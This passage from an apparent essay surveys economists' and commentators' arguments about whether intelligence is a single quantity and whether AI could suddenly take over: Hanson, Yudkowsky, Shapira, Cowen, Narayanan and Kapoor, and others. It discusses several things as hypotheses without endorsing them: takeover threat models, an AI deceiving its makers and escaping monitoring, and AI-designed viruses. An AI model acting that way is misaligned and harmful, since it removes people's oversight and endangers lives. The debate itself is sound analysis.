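Hanson also gave a historical example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people in history have had such a head start on such a general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

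Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He pointed to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes its own structure. The mouse made engineers' work easier without making them cleverer, whereas an AI that improved its own design would change the thing doing the designing. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than teams of people with tools do.

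Engelbart's failure is good evidence that early insight isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence about machines that do the research themselves, because he never had such a machine.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. One is "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Most of the others have nothing to do with how minds work. Rivals copy what leaks out, firms buy parts from one another, and shared standards make copying easier. He thinks leaks explain why the winners in farming and industry gained smaller leads than the first successful form of life, which seems to have wiped out every other form. His argument about markets could therefore be right even if his argument about minds is wrong.

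### Architecture or content

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street. By then much of their disagreement was about a mind's architecture, or overall design, and its content, the many facts, skills and small tricks it has picked up. Yudkowsky thought that powerful discoveries about architecture were still to come, and that the first team to make one might get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought such discoveries were rare and that most of a mind's power comes from its content, which takes many people a long time to gather. In 2008 he had even defended Cyc, a project that paid people to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because its developers took content seriously.

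*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of Hanson's case that fits fifteen arguments into one sentence. Hanson says that over sixty years of AI research, high-level architecture made only a modest difference to how well systems performed, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He also says that most research progress and most economic growth do not come from a few geniuses. He compares brains to cities and economies, in which having many good details matters more than the overall plan. He says the story of a secret team whose AI conquers the world resembles the plot of a supervillain comic.

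Of the fifteen, Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees matters most to the question of whether intelligence is one thing. Hanson says that people outdid chimpanzees mainly by sharing culture, and that culture probably has a threshold. As a toy example, suppose everyone who knows a trick teaches it to 0.9 others on average. If 100 people know it now, 90 will know it in the next generation and 81 in the one after, and eventually it dies out. If each person teaches 1.1 others, the numbers rise to 110 and 121, and the trick survives long enough for someone to build on it. A brain only slightly better at copying could therefore make an enormous difference to what a species achieves.

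This weakens the argument from chimpanzees, because a huge gap in results needn't come from a huge gap in brains. Hanson adds that whatever first set humans apart let them innovate faster, though it didn't immediately make them perform better. But copying can't fully explain the gap, because somebody has to think of each trick before anyone can copy it.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the studies Hanson cites make a weaker case than his confident sentences suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

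In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, and Yudkowsky saw this as support for his view. The program started with the rules, played against itself for three days, and surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A fairly simple general method had replaced centuries of accumulated human knowledge about the game. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson agreed that the original AlphaGo was a lump, meaning an unusually large step, but said that computer science had produced lumps of that size for seventy years. He said people in the 1960s had expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they didn't appreciate how many kinds of problem there are.

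Hanson cares about lumps because they determine when to start worrying. Suppose the average forecast for human-level AI is two hundred years. If it will arrive in one lump at an unpredictable moment, the chance that it arrives next year is about 1 in 200, and preparing now might be wise. If it will arrive through thousands of small gains, it will take two hundred years, give or take perhaps 10 percent, and people can prepare later, when they know what they are dealing with.

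As evidence that progress is rarely lumpy, he points out that the performance of the best locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He also notes that the most famous papers in any field receive only a small share of its citations. Citations are an odd measure of progress, though, because they record what researchers mention, and an idea that every engineer uses may be cited no more than one that a few professors argue about.

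### The theory of betterness

In June 2011 Hanson wrote a parody of the intelligence explosion. Somebody discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organized, and better at theories of betterness. After a few rounds this person can improve anything and could soon rule the world, so everyone else must hope the discoverer is nice. The story is silly because "better" mostly describes what people want, and there is little reason to expect one powerful theory of how to improve jokes, sleep and armies. Hanson thinks "intelligence" means much the same thing as "better", restricted to mental tasks.

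Some commenters on his blog called this a false analogy. One argued that nobody could say what a general mechanism of betterness would be, since it would have to produce better cups of tea, better cars and better girlfriends. The commenter said it is reasonable to look for a mechanism behind many kinds of intelligent behavior, and that mocking the first idea does not refute the second. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence pretty much is a theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to "add great power".

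The analogy works against anyone who defines intelligence by success and then assumes that something inside the mind must correspond to the definition. But it can't show that nothing does. We would have to study translators and programmers to learn whether better translation and better programming share a mechanism, since using the word "better" for both isn't evidence either way.

Another commenter pointed out that improving a mind might not require a theory. Engineers with a brain running as software could add neurons and see whether it ran mazes better, or copy the part that handles hearing and feed it other kinds of data, then keep whatever worked. AI's later progress was closer to this than to either a grand theory or a library of handmade tools. Researchers trained larger networks, tested them and kept the designs that did well, often without knowing why they did.

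Other readers gave reasons to agree with Hanson. One wrote that making a complicated video game run 20 percent more efficiently would probably be possible but hard, and that each further gain would be harder. Another doubted that an AI could tell a smarter version of itself from one that was smarter and insane. That is a real difficulty for goals and judgment, but less of one for skills that a test can measure, because even a weak chess player can see who won.

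The comparison was still in use in 2023. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of his media appearances, includes a podcast with Richard Hanania from March of that year called "Waiting for the Betterness Explosion".

### Thousands of modules and one blacksmith

Hanson set out his argument most fully in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He complained that Bostrom spent three hundred pages on how to control a suddenly powerful AI but hardly argued that one was likely.

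He begins with a definition. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. If we measure by economic value, people still did most of the mental tasks worth doing in 2014, and Hanson thinks this was because evolution had filled their brains with well-honed modules. Most tasks use many modules at once. (He adds that this alone could explain the g factor, even if the quality of each module varied independently.)

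Software also consists of modules, and programmers had spent about seventy years building libraries of them. An innovator might improve a module, add a new one, or find a new way to combine several. Much of this work is repetitive because software is fragile, and a module that works in one setting often needs a slightly different version for another. Programmers try to avoid this by writing more abstract code that works in many settings, but Hanson says this is usually hard. In his nine years in AI, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

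Hanson argues from these premises that a takeover is implausible. To overtake the world, a project must innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. A system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so one that innovates much better needs thousands of much better modules. Hanson thinks improving that many modules would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

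Better software may make it easier to write better software, but if this helps a project's rivals nearly as much as the project itself, the project gains little on them. It could keep its discoveries secret so that nobody else could build on them, but then it couldn't sell them and would have less money to grow.

Hanson then compares superintelligence to industry. He asks readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it about in the town square, commanding everyone to bow down. We know this is silly because industry is in thousands of places, took thousands of inventions, and needs thousands of people to run it. Similarly, he argues, intelligence is only a name for doing many mental tasks well by using many good modules,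 so "there's no one place to improve it".

That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. Health is also a name for many things going well in many organs, yet clean water improved many of them at once. Hanson must also claim that engineers have to build or improve mental modules more or less separately, which was a fair description of most software in 2014. The blacksmith story has the same gap. No blacksmith could have conquered a town with a steam engine, but the steam engine proved useful in mines, mills, ships and railways.

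A reader objected that the fastest changes come from asking a better question, which doesn't require better modules. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in maternity wards by getting doctors to wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean transformed trade by making the shipping container the unit of transport. Both men used things that already existed. But these examples give little support to the case for a sudden takeover. Most of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his advice during his lifetime, and containers needed new cranes, ports and international standards, which other people developed over many years.

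Hanson allows one exception. Someone might move a lot of intelligence from people to machines at once, without having to create it. He had in mind ems, copies of human brains running on computers. An em that almost works isn't very useful, so the first working one could cause a sudden jump. He set this possibility aside because his review was about software. Language models make it more relevant than he expected, since their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

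### Why people might believe in one great AGI

Hanson later tried to explain why so many people disagree with him. *AGI Is Sacred* applies his theory that people idealize what they hold sacred, set it sharply apart from ordinary things, and expect it to be free of mess, decay and internal conflict. He thinks people's move from admiring AI to talking about AGI resembled the move from many ancient gods, with varied abilities and characters, to the single perfect God of Christianity.

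In the scenario Hanson considers the natural projection of past trends, competing organizations run many kinds of AI system, most of them specialized and none far ahead of the rest. Abilities improve at roughly steady rates and reach the human level at different times. New systems replace obsolete ones, and systems don't always work well together. AI takes a growing share of the economy, and economic growth may accelerate enormously.

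He contrasts this with thirteen assumptions that he finds common in discussions of AGI. The first group concerns unity. People usually imagine one unspecialized kind of AGI, at least as good as humans at everything, that can apply any of its tools to any problem without hitting incompatible formats or disputes over ownership. They also imagine a perfectly orderly mind, with consistent beliefs, one long-term plan, no factions, and values that sit in a separate module that its owner can freeze forever.

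Other assumptions exempt AGI from problems that affect all known software. Large programs rot, meaning that each change makes the next one harder, until their owners discard them and start again. An AGI supposedly improves every part of itself without limit and never rots. It can also supposedly persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and deceive its makers from early in its development, even when they have AI advisers. Yet it is assumed to cooperate well with other AGIs and be unable to deceive them. Finally, there is often assumed to be only one AGI, which is supposed to appear suddenly, and influencing its arrival is supposed to be the most important thing anyone can do.

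Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. Someone could as easily explain Hanson's default scenario by saying that economists like competitive markets. The list is more useful as a set of separate claims to check. Hanson says he is describing common assumptions, not defining AGI.

Pessimists don't need all of the claims to be true. A persuasive AI could be dangerous without being able to convince everyone of everything, and a frozen module of values is close to what many pessimists wish engineers knew how to build. But the list is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that an advanced AI's many abilities will work together smoothly. Large organizations contain a lot of intelligence and often waste it on internal disputes.

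### Shapira's replies

Liron Shapira, who now hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk, shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger. In 2023, after Hanson restated his position, Shapira replied with *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. His main objection is that Hanson predicts the future by extending historical trends, and Shapira doesn't see when this is legitimate. Nobody would use past growth rates to estimate whether a 100-megaton bomb could cause human extinction. We would think about what the bomb does, and Shapira wants to think about superintelligence in the same way.

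Hanson argued that a takeover requires several unlikely things to happen together. The project must keep rivals from using its key innovation, the system must solve the coordination problems that hamper large organizations, and it must be a full agent rather than just a tool. Shapira replied that a superintelligence could create its own economy from scratch, that its powers would far exceed the difficulty of coordinating itself, and that only a small modification would be needed to turn a superintelligent tool into an agent.

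The first two replies assume a system that has already pulled far ahead, but Hanson is asking how it gets there. A commenter made the same objection, saying that Shapira couldn't use the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Another reader answered that developers might miss this growth even if the AI wasn't yet superintelligent, because in 2023 they had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing like a circuit breaker to stop a training run. Hanson said that Shapira offered no better basis than historical trends for estimating how fast things would change.

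Hanson and Shapira debated for two hours in 2024. Shapira said that intelligence, which he also calls optimization power, is a single dimension that engineers could raise far beyond the human level within one mind. Hanson said there is no single engine of that kind. He said growth comes from collecting and spreading innovations, and that spreading them matters more.

Shapira replied that spreading innovations would be trivial inside one giant AI, since one part could send them to another in less than a millisecond. This is a good answer to Hanson's point about slow diffusion only if a single system already produces, at a rate that rivals the whole world's, innovations worth spreading.

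Shapira's example of what one brain can do was Einstein, who produced special relativity in 1905 and general relativity ten years later. Shapira thinks it would be strange to credit culture for this, and he asked whether apes that were very good at copying would ever produce a physicist. But the example partly supports Hanson. General relativity uses a kind of geometry that mathematicians had worked out decades earlier, and Einstein needed a friend's help to learn it. He was far better at physics than others who had the same books, but he couldn't have finished the theory without them.

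Shapira also imagined someone in 1970 claiming that people play chess well because they have culture, such as books of openings and lessons from old games. That would have sounded sensible, but the program AlphaZero later reached a superhuman level starting from only the rules. Chess suits his argument because a computer can easily play millions of games against itself, and there is no comparable way to practice running a hospital.

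Hanson puts the chance of doom below 1 percent because it would require about seven assumptions to all be true. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the probability is 1 in 128, or 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that they aren't independent. If a system improves by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with ours, its owners' monitoring has probably failed already. If the first assumption has an even chance but each of the other six is 90 percent likely once the earlier ones are true, the probability is about 27 percent. Nobody knows the correct numbers, but the result depends heavily on whether the assumptions are independent.

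Shapira concluded that his disagreement with Hanson depends on whether a single mind can become a vastly superhuman optimizer and whether economic data would give enough warning. Hanson tracks how many jobs machines take over and expects that number to climb before anything terrible happens. Shapira compares this to a tiger in the 1700s waiting for figures on the Industrial Revolution. Tigers adapt by evolution, much too slowly to respond to factories, and he thinks people may be similarly slow compared with AI. Hanson expects people to keep up because they will have AI of their own.

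### Hanson since ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made Hanson's views newly relevant. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists eight conversations about AI in the first half of May 2023, including ones with Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about AI risk.

Hanson kept this view after language models appeared. In early 2023 he wrote that the new chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which he described as self-improving, very broadly capable agents with hidden intentions. He added that impressive demonstrations had set off bursts of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since the 1930s, and that each time people had wrongly expected machines to take all the jobs soon. In the 2024 debate he still thought human-level AI might be a century away. Shapira argued that language models could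 already answer arbitrary questions in English and connect subjects that no earlier program had connected. Hanson measured progress by the share of human work that AI had replaced, which had changed little.

So Hanson didn't concede in these exchanges that one trained model covering many tasks was evidence against separate modules. His reply has some merit, since a model can attempt a thousand kinds of work without doing them well enough for someone to pay for the results. But both statements predate the systems of 2025 and 2026, so they don't show what he thinks of those systems.

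### How much of the argument survives

Hanson's claim that engineers must build mental tools more or less one at a time has fared worst. A single language model can translate, write programs and explain tax law, and its developers didn't write a module for each. They trained it on an enormous collection of text and then trained it further. Hanson was wrong about how someone would have to acquire competence, but he could still be right about what it consists of, because the model may well contain thousands of small mechanisms.

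He was closer to the truth about content. An untrained network contains no knowledge, and a language model's usefulness comes largely from billions of pages that a very large community wrote over centuries. Cyc's staff tried to enter that content by hand, but a general learning method absorbed far more of it from ordinary text. So Yudkowsky was right that one general method could do a great deal, and Hanson was right that it would need a mass of detail gathered by others. The result resembles Hanson's exception for ems because a lot of human ability moved into machines together.

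Hanson's doubts about architecture also seem to have held up better than his doubts about breadth. Much of the progress came from more computing power, as he would have expected, since he thinks hardware drives software. But this supports the other side too, because adding computing power comes close to improving everything at once, as Alexander's argument from the bitter lesson implies.

The market part of his case has held up best. No secret project has suddenly come to dominate the world, and companies have repeatedly matched one another's models. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on the future of AI, predicted something like this in a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's post. He compared AI with aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France, when people saw that airplanes worked and money and talent poured in. He thought the feedback loop ran through the whole industry.

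That success is less reassuring than it would have been in 2008, because the view Hanson attacks has changed. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that many people had distanced themselves from the original scenario. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety now believe AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at nearly every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very fast. None of this requires a tiny project or a secret, and several large companies could go through it at about the same time. Hanson's argument that a small team can't out-innovate the world doesn't apply to an industry that already has much of the world's computing power, or to a large company that uses its share to automate its own research.

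His forecast of a century or more has also held up poorly. He told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised if any researcher with broad experience said human-level AI was almost here. Within four years, language models were passing professional exams and writing working software, and many experienced researchers had begun to say that human-level AI might be close.

In the same interview, Hanson named two kinds of evidence that could change his view of intelligence. One was important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. The other was a single innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. Training one large network on text is a plausible example of the second, though it developed over several years, on ever more hardware, and every major AI company now does it.

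## Other economists and commentators: Caplan, Cowen, Smith, Hanania, Narayanan and Kapoor

Several other economists and commentators share Hanson's doubts about an AI takeover, but most for different reasons. Hanson thinks intelligence is many things, while the others mostly treat it as one thing, or leave the question open, and argue that more of it helps less than people expect.

In a farming analogy, Hanson thinks of intelligence as equipment, while someone who believes in diminishing returns thinks of it as fertilizer. "Farm equipment" is a name for tractors, plows, pumps and barns, so no factory can make more equipment in general. Fertilizer is a single product, and a farmer can easily buy twice as much, but the tenth bag on a field adds less than the first because by then the crop is short of water or light.

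Evidence against one view needn't count against the other. If an AI model improved at every mental task together, that would count against the equipment view, but it wouldn't show how much the improvement was worth.

Bryan Caplan, Tyler Cowen and Richard Hanania base their arguments mainly on low returns to intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect low returns, and they reject the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale. Noah Smith takes the argument about low returns seriously but has become more afraid of AI anyway.

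### Whether smart people make themselves smarter

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson, responded to the e-book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate in a short post for Econlib (2013). He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He wrote that people with high IQs typically don't get smarter as adults, and neither do those who devote their lives to studying intelligence. He added that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so each gain should be smaller than the last.

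Caplan's first point works only if IQ measures something more basic than a collection of skills. One reader replied that people do learn to study better, rehearse music more efficiently and pick up cues in conversation. If intelligence is just many skills, they are making themselves more intelligent. So Caplan reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's from nearly the opposite view of intelligence.

Another reader pointed out that people with high IQs have no good way to modify their brains, whereas an AI might be able to rewrite its own code. This seems to me a serious problem for Caplan, because all his evidence comes from minds that lack the tools to modify themselves.

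His point about leveling off is probably right, but it doesn't determine where the process stops. In Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time, the total gain stayed near 21 percent only because the first gain was small. If the first round added fifty times the human level and each later round added half as much as the one before, the process would stop at about a hundred times the human level.

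In 2017 Caplan bet Yudkowsky that the world would not end by 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan has paid Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. He admits AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction. He says doomers who took their own view seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years.

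Ignoring interest, this bet breaks even for someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the world will end by 2030. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent has good reason to be very worried and to turn Caplan down.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Hanania, a political commentator, set out his version of the diminishing-returns argument in his February 2023 essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* The title refers to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Hanania warned that his confidence was low and that he was a novice on AI.

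Hanania thinks extra intelligence can be useless because some problems are too easy and others are too hard. Once someone understands why five times five is twenty-five, being cleverer doesn't help. Asked how the United States could bring democracy to China, a person with an IQ of 120 will probably say something more sensible than a person with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He suspects most problems are of these two kinds. We pay attention to the few in between, such as writing a great novel, because that is where people differ. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, quoted the argument that month in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk*.

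Hanania counted taking over the world among the problems that are too hard even for a very intelligent AI. Self-play works for chess because a simulated game is the same as a real one. An AI that wanted to practice world conquest would need an accurate model of the world, and it could check that model only if it already had the control it was trying to get. Social life also gets complicated quickly as the number of people grows. Three people at a party form three pairs, but six form fifteen. Hanania suggested that a very intelligent paperclip maker would understand this, give up on conquest and make its company more efficient.

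Hanania's readers replied that killing people is easier than controlling them. An AI that could design a deadly enough virus wouldn't have to understand Chinese politics. A president can kill millions of people with nuclear weapons without understanding any of them. In a follow-up, Hanania accepted this and said complexity theory now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem. He preferred the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of his argument, in which an AI still has to run experiments and gather data at the speed the world allows. Hanania thought this might at least give people some time.

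So whether returns to intelligence diminish depends on the goal. Hanania's original argument is a fair reason to doubt that an AI could manipulate its way to the top of every government, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could succeed if it only needed people out of the way.

Hanania doesn't deny that the g factor is real, and he called the usual objections to it ridiculous when he introduced an email exchange with Pinker, also in early 2023. But he suggested that arguing about g had primed people to picture intelligence as a real thing on a linear scale that also covers other species and machines. This is plausible for people who spent years defending IQ tests, but it fits Yudkowsky badly, because he treats g as weak evidence and argues instead from a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Hanania added that his conversations with Pinker and Hanson had shifted his views quite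 a bit, and he presented Pinker's idea that intelligence is multifaceted with some sympathy.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that no amount of skill can remove, and that people are already close to that limit.

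Suppose a candidate really has a 70 percent chance of winning, and we score forecasts by their average squared error, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.21. A slightly worse one says 65 percent and scores 0.2125. The perfect forecaster's score is only about 1 percent better, because most of the error comes from the uncertainty of the election itself.

But the candidate's chance is 70 percent only given what the forecasters know. If someone found a pattern that everyone else had missed in millions of local news stories, the right forecast might be 95 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have to claim that human teams already extract nearly everything useful from the available information. That claim may be wrong, but we can test it, unlike most claims in this debate.

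Small advantages can also add up. Someone with a 51 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after ten thousand bets. Similarly, an AI that made many thousands of decisions a day could gain a lot of money or influence even if its extra intelligence made each decision only slightly better than a person's.

### When something else runs short

Cowen, also at George Mason, argues that the rest of the economy limits how much added intelligence can increase production. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in January 2025, he asked listeners to imagine five factors of production, the inputs an economy needs to make things. If intelligence becomes plentiful, the other four hold back production more than before, and each further bit of intelligence is worth less. He gave cost disease as an example of the same problem. Barbers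 and string quartets can't speed up much, so they take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

A textbook formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose output is the product of five factors, including intelligence, each raised to the power of one-fifth. Doubling intelligence then raises output by 15 percent, and multiplying it by a thousand raises output only about fourfold.

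Patel asked Cowen what he would say, in retrospect, to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard about modern growth rates and responded by citing bottlenecks. Cowen said he hoped he and the farmer would agree. The farmer's doubts would have held for well over three thousand years before proving badly wrong.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy. The name comes from the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so every job a newcomer takes leaves one fewer for everyone else. Mowshowitz thought Cowen treated the demand for thinking as fixed, when people with access to more intelligence would find new uses for it. He also thought Cowen's own estimates implied more growth than Cowen predicted, and that the conversation made sense only if AI improved little beyond its current form.

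The charge isn't quite fair, because diminishing returns don't require a fixed demand. In the formula above, more intelligence always raises output. The reply would be stronger if it addressed the other four factors. If intelligent machines could also design and run better robots and power plants, so that three of the five factors grew a thousandfold, output would rise about 63-fold instead of fourfold. Cowen and his critics disagree mostly about how far intelligence can produce the other things that are scarce.

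Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, though in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* he calls this "very much a guess". He notes that growth in North America has rarely been far from 2 percent a year. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent is about 16 percent larger after thirty years. He later told Sana Labs in an interview that the revolution in coding had already arrived, but that it was an open question how much the improvement in coding would help everything else. He compared it with the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised productivity growth in the United States by about half a point. He said that established institutions adapt slowly and that startups can take a generation to replace them.

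Cowen doesn't appear to have published a view on whether intelligence is one thing. He speaks of "IQ or intelligence" as a single factor, but economists also speak of labor as a single factor without thinking that dentists and roofers are interchangeable. His contribution to a Free Press symposium on superintelligence, quoted in New Savanna's *Superintelligence, WTF* (2025), was about capability. He expected future AIs to be very smart and useful but to have significant limitations, and he didn't expect superintelligence soon.

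He still seemed unpersuaded in September 2026, when he was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use, according to Matthew Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). Yglesias answered that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, had paid off well. That advice is consistent with their fears, because someone who thinks AI will become extremely powerful and then kill everyone should expect chip companies to do very well in the meantime, and no investment pays out afterward.

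Narayanan and Kapoor give historical evidence for slow change. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and workers around production lines. The same thing may be happening with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of practice and feedback much like the one AlphaZero used to learn chess, but they took over two decades rather than hours because mistakes on the road can hurt people.

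These are delays, though, and they don't show how large the eventual effect will be. Electricity did transform factories in the end.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Hanson that intelligence isn't one quantity. They say it isn't well defined as a comparison between species, so nobody can measure it on a single scale. But they think the more important mistake is to worry about intelligence at all, rather than about power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment.

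People have changed very little biologically since prehistoric times, yet with knowledge and tools they can now alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we are in a sense already superintelligent compared with our ancestors, and that AI is another tool that adds to what people can do. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

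Chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed and think few important tasks are like this. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they dispute that very capable systems will get power one way or another. Many pessimists assume this, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from getting power. They suggest limiting what each system can access, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

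I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power matters more than any score, but pessimists can agree. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence partly as the ability to steer the world, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call power. The harder question is whether people will stay in charge when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. If an AI makes better and faster decisions than its supervisor, a company has a reason to stop waiting for the supervisor. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, which is reassuring only while the errors are common. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and armies may have the strongest reasons to let machines act without waiting for people.

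Their view of AI methods is less pluralist than their view of minds. They describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the work needed to make a computer do a new task. Machine learning, for example, replaced hand-written rules with collections of examples. This is a limited form of unity of improvement. But they doubt that the ladder leads to a system that can do everything without further work. Learning efficiently from a few examples may look like one remaining step but require different methods in different settings. Even with general methods, social media companies still need about a million lines of code to turn a recommendation model into a product.

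Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who came around to their view because GPT-5 had disappointed some users might have misunderstood the view. They expect the effects of AI to come slowly even if the methods improve very quickly.

On November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They also charted opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They say that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously, while people who defend existing institutions take only the bottlenecks seriously. They want more people to take both seriously. If AI speeds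 up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how to make the trials faster.

They don't mention whether intelligence is one thing in the four theses that summarize their outlook. They do say in the essay that they take seriously recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research), and they now plan to measure it regularly. This is mainly a change of emphasis, because they had already allowed in the 2025 essay that such a process might be possible, though they expected automation to increase gradually instead. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. If the gap lasts, it will count against the view that gains in one kind of ability spread to all the others.

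### Better minds and more minds

Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, is the only one of the six who clearly changed his mind in 2026. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, he had said he was not very afraid that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In February 2026, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he had become much more worried about a catastrophe than he was in 2023. He had thought of language models as programs that could only talk to people, and had not foreseen that they would learn to write software and carry out long tasks by themselves. When Shapira later debated him about his new position, agentic AI again came up as one of the reasons for it.

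Smith's greatest fear is that a terrorist will get an AI to design a hundred deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. He also worries that farm machinery could stop working once AI writes all its software, but less so, because no company has a monopoly on AI and people could probably use another system to fix the problem. Neither scenario requires intelligence to be one thing. The first requires skills in biology and hacking, and a person who wants to use them.

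Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, also wrote that intelligence doesn't have a single measure, as distance and time do, but that AI is or soon will be the most intelligent thing on the planet in any sense that matters in practice. He compared AI to a submarine, which doesn't swim like a fish but is faster than any fish.

By July 2026 Smith was asking why so little had changed. In an essay on Noahpinion, he noted that AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while employment looked much the same and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. One explanation he considers is that people are already close to the limit in some kinds of thinking. Smith says that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about math is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao will sound like a fairly smart normal person when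 discussing where to get lunch, perhaps because nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch.

Smith doesn't think this would stop AI from transforming the economy, because machines have other advantages. The most obvious is that anyone with enough money and electricity can add more of them by building another data center, while the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. So the returns to more minds could be high even if the returns to better minds are low. One of Hanania's readers had made a similar point about speed. No AI can beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe by being cleverer, but it would win if the two had to play a million games in a week.

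This makes diminishing returns less reassuring. Ten million copies of an AI no smarter than a good scientist might still be dangerous if they worked together, though they would face Cowen's bottlenecks too.

Smith also thinks AI might find regularities that are too complicated for people to understand or explain to each other. He calls these "cloud laws" and gives language as an example, since linguists never reduced it to simple rules but language models can use it fluently. If economics or politics has similar patterns, AI might be able to reduce some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible.

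His remaining example is the German company Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. Nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how it does this. The knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, which Smith thinks is why no rival has managed to steal it. But he expects that companies could put sensors in their factories and smart glasses on their workers, and that AI could then learn from the recordings and suggest improvements. In that case, intelligence might still depend on thousands of separate tricks, as Hanson believes, but one system could collect them much faster than people ever did.

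## Pinker, Kelly, Chollet and LeCun: general intelligence as a mistaken idea

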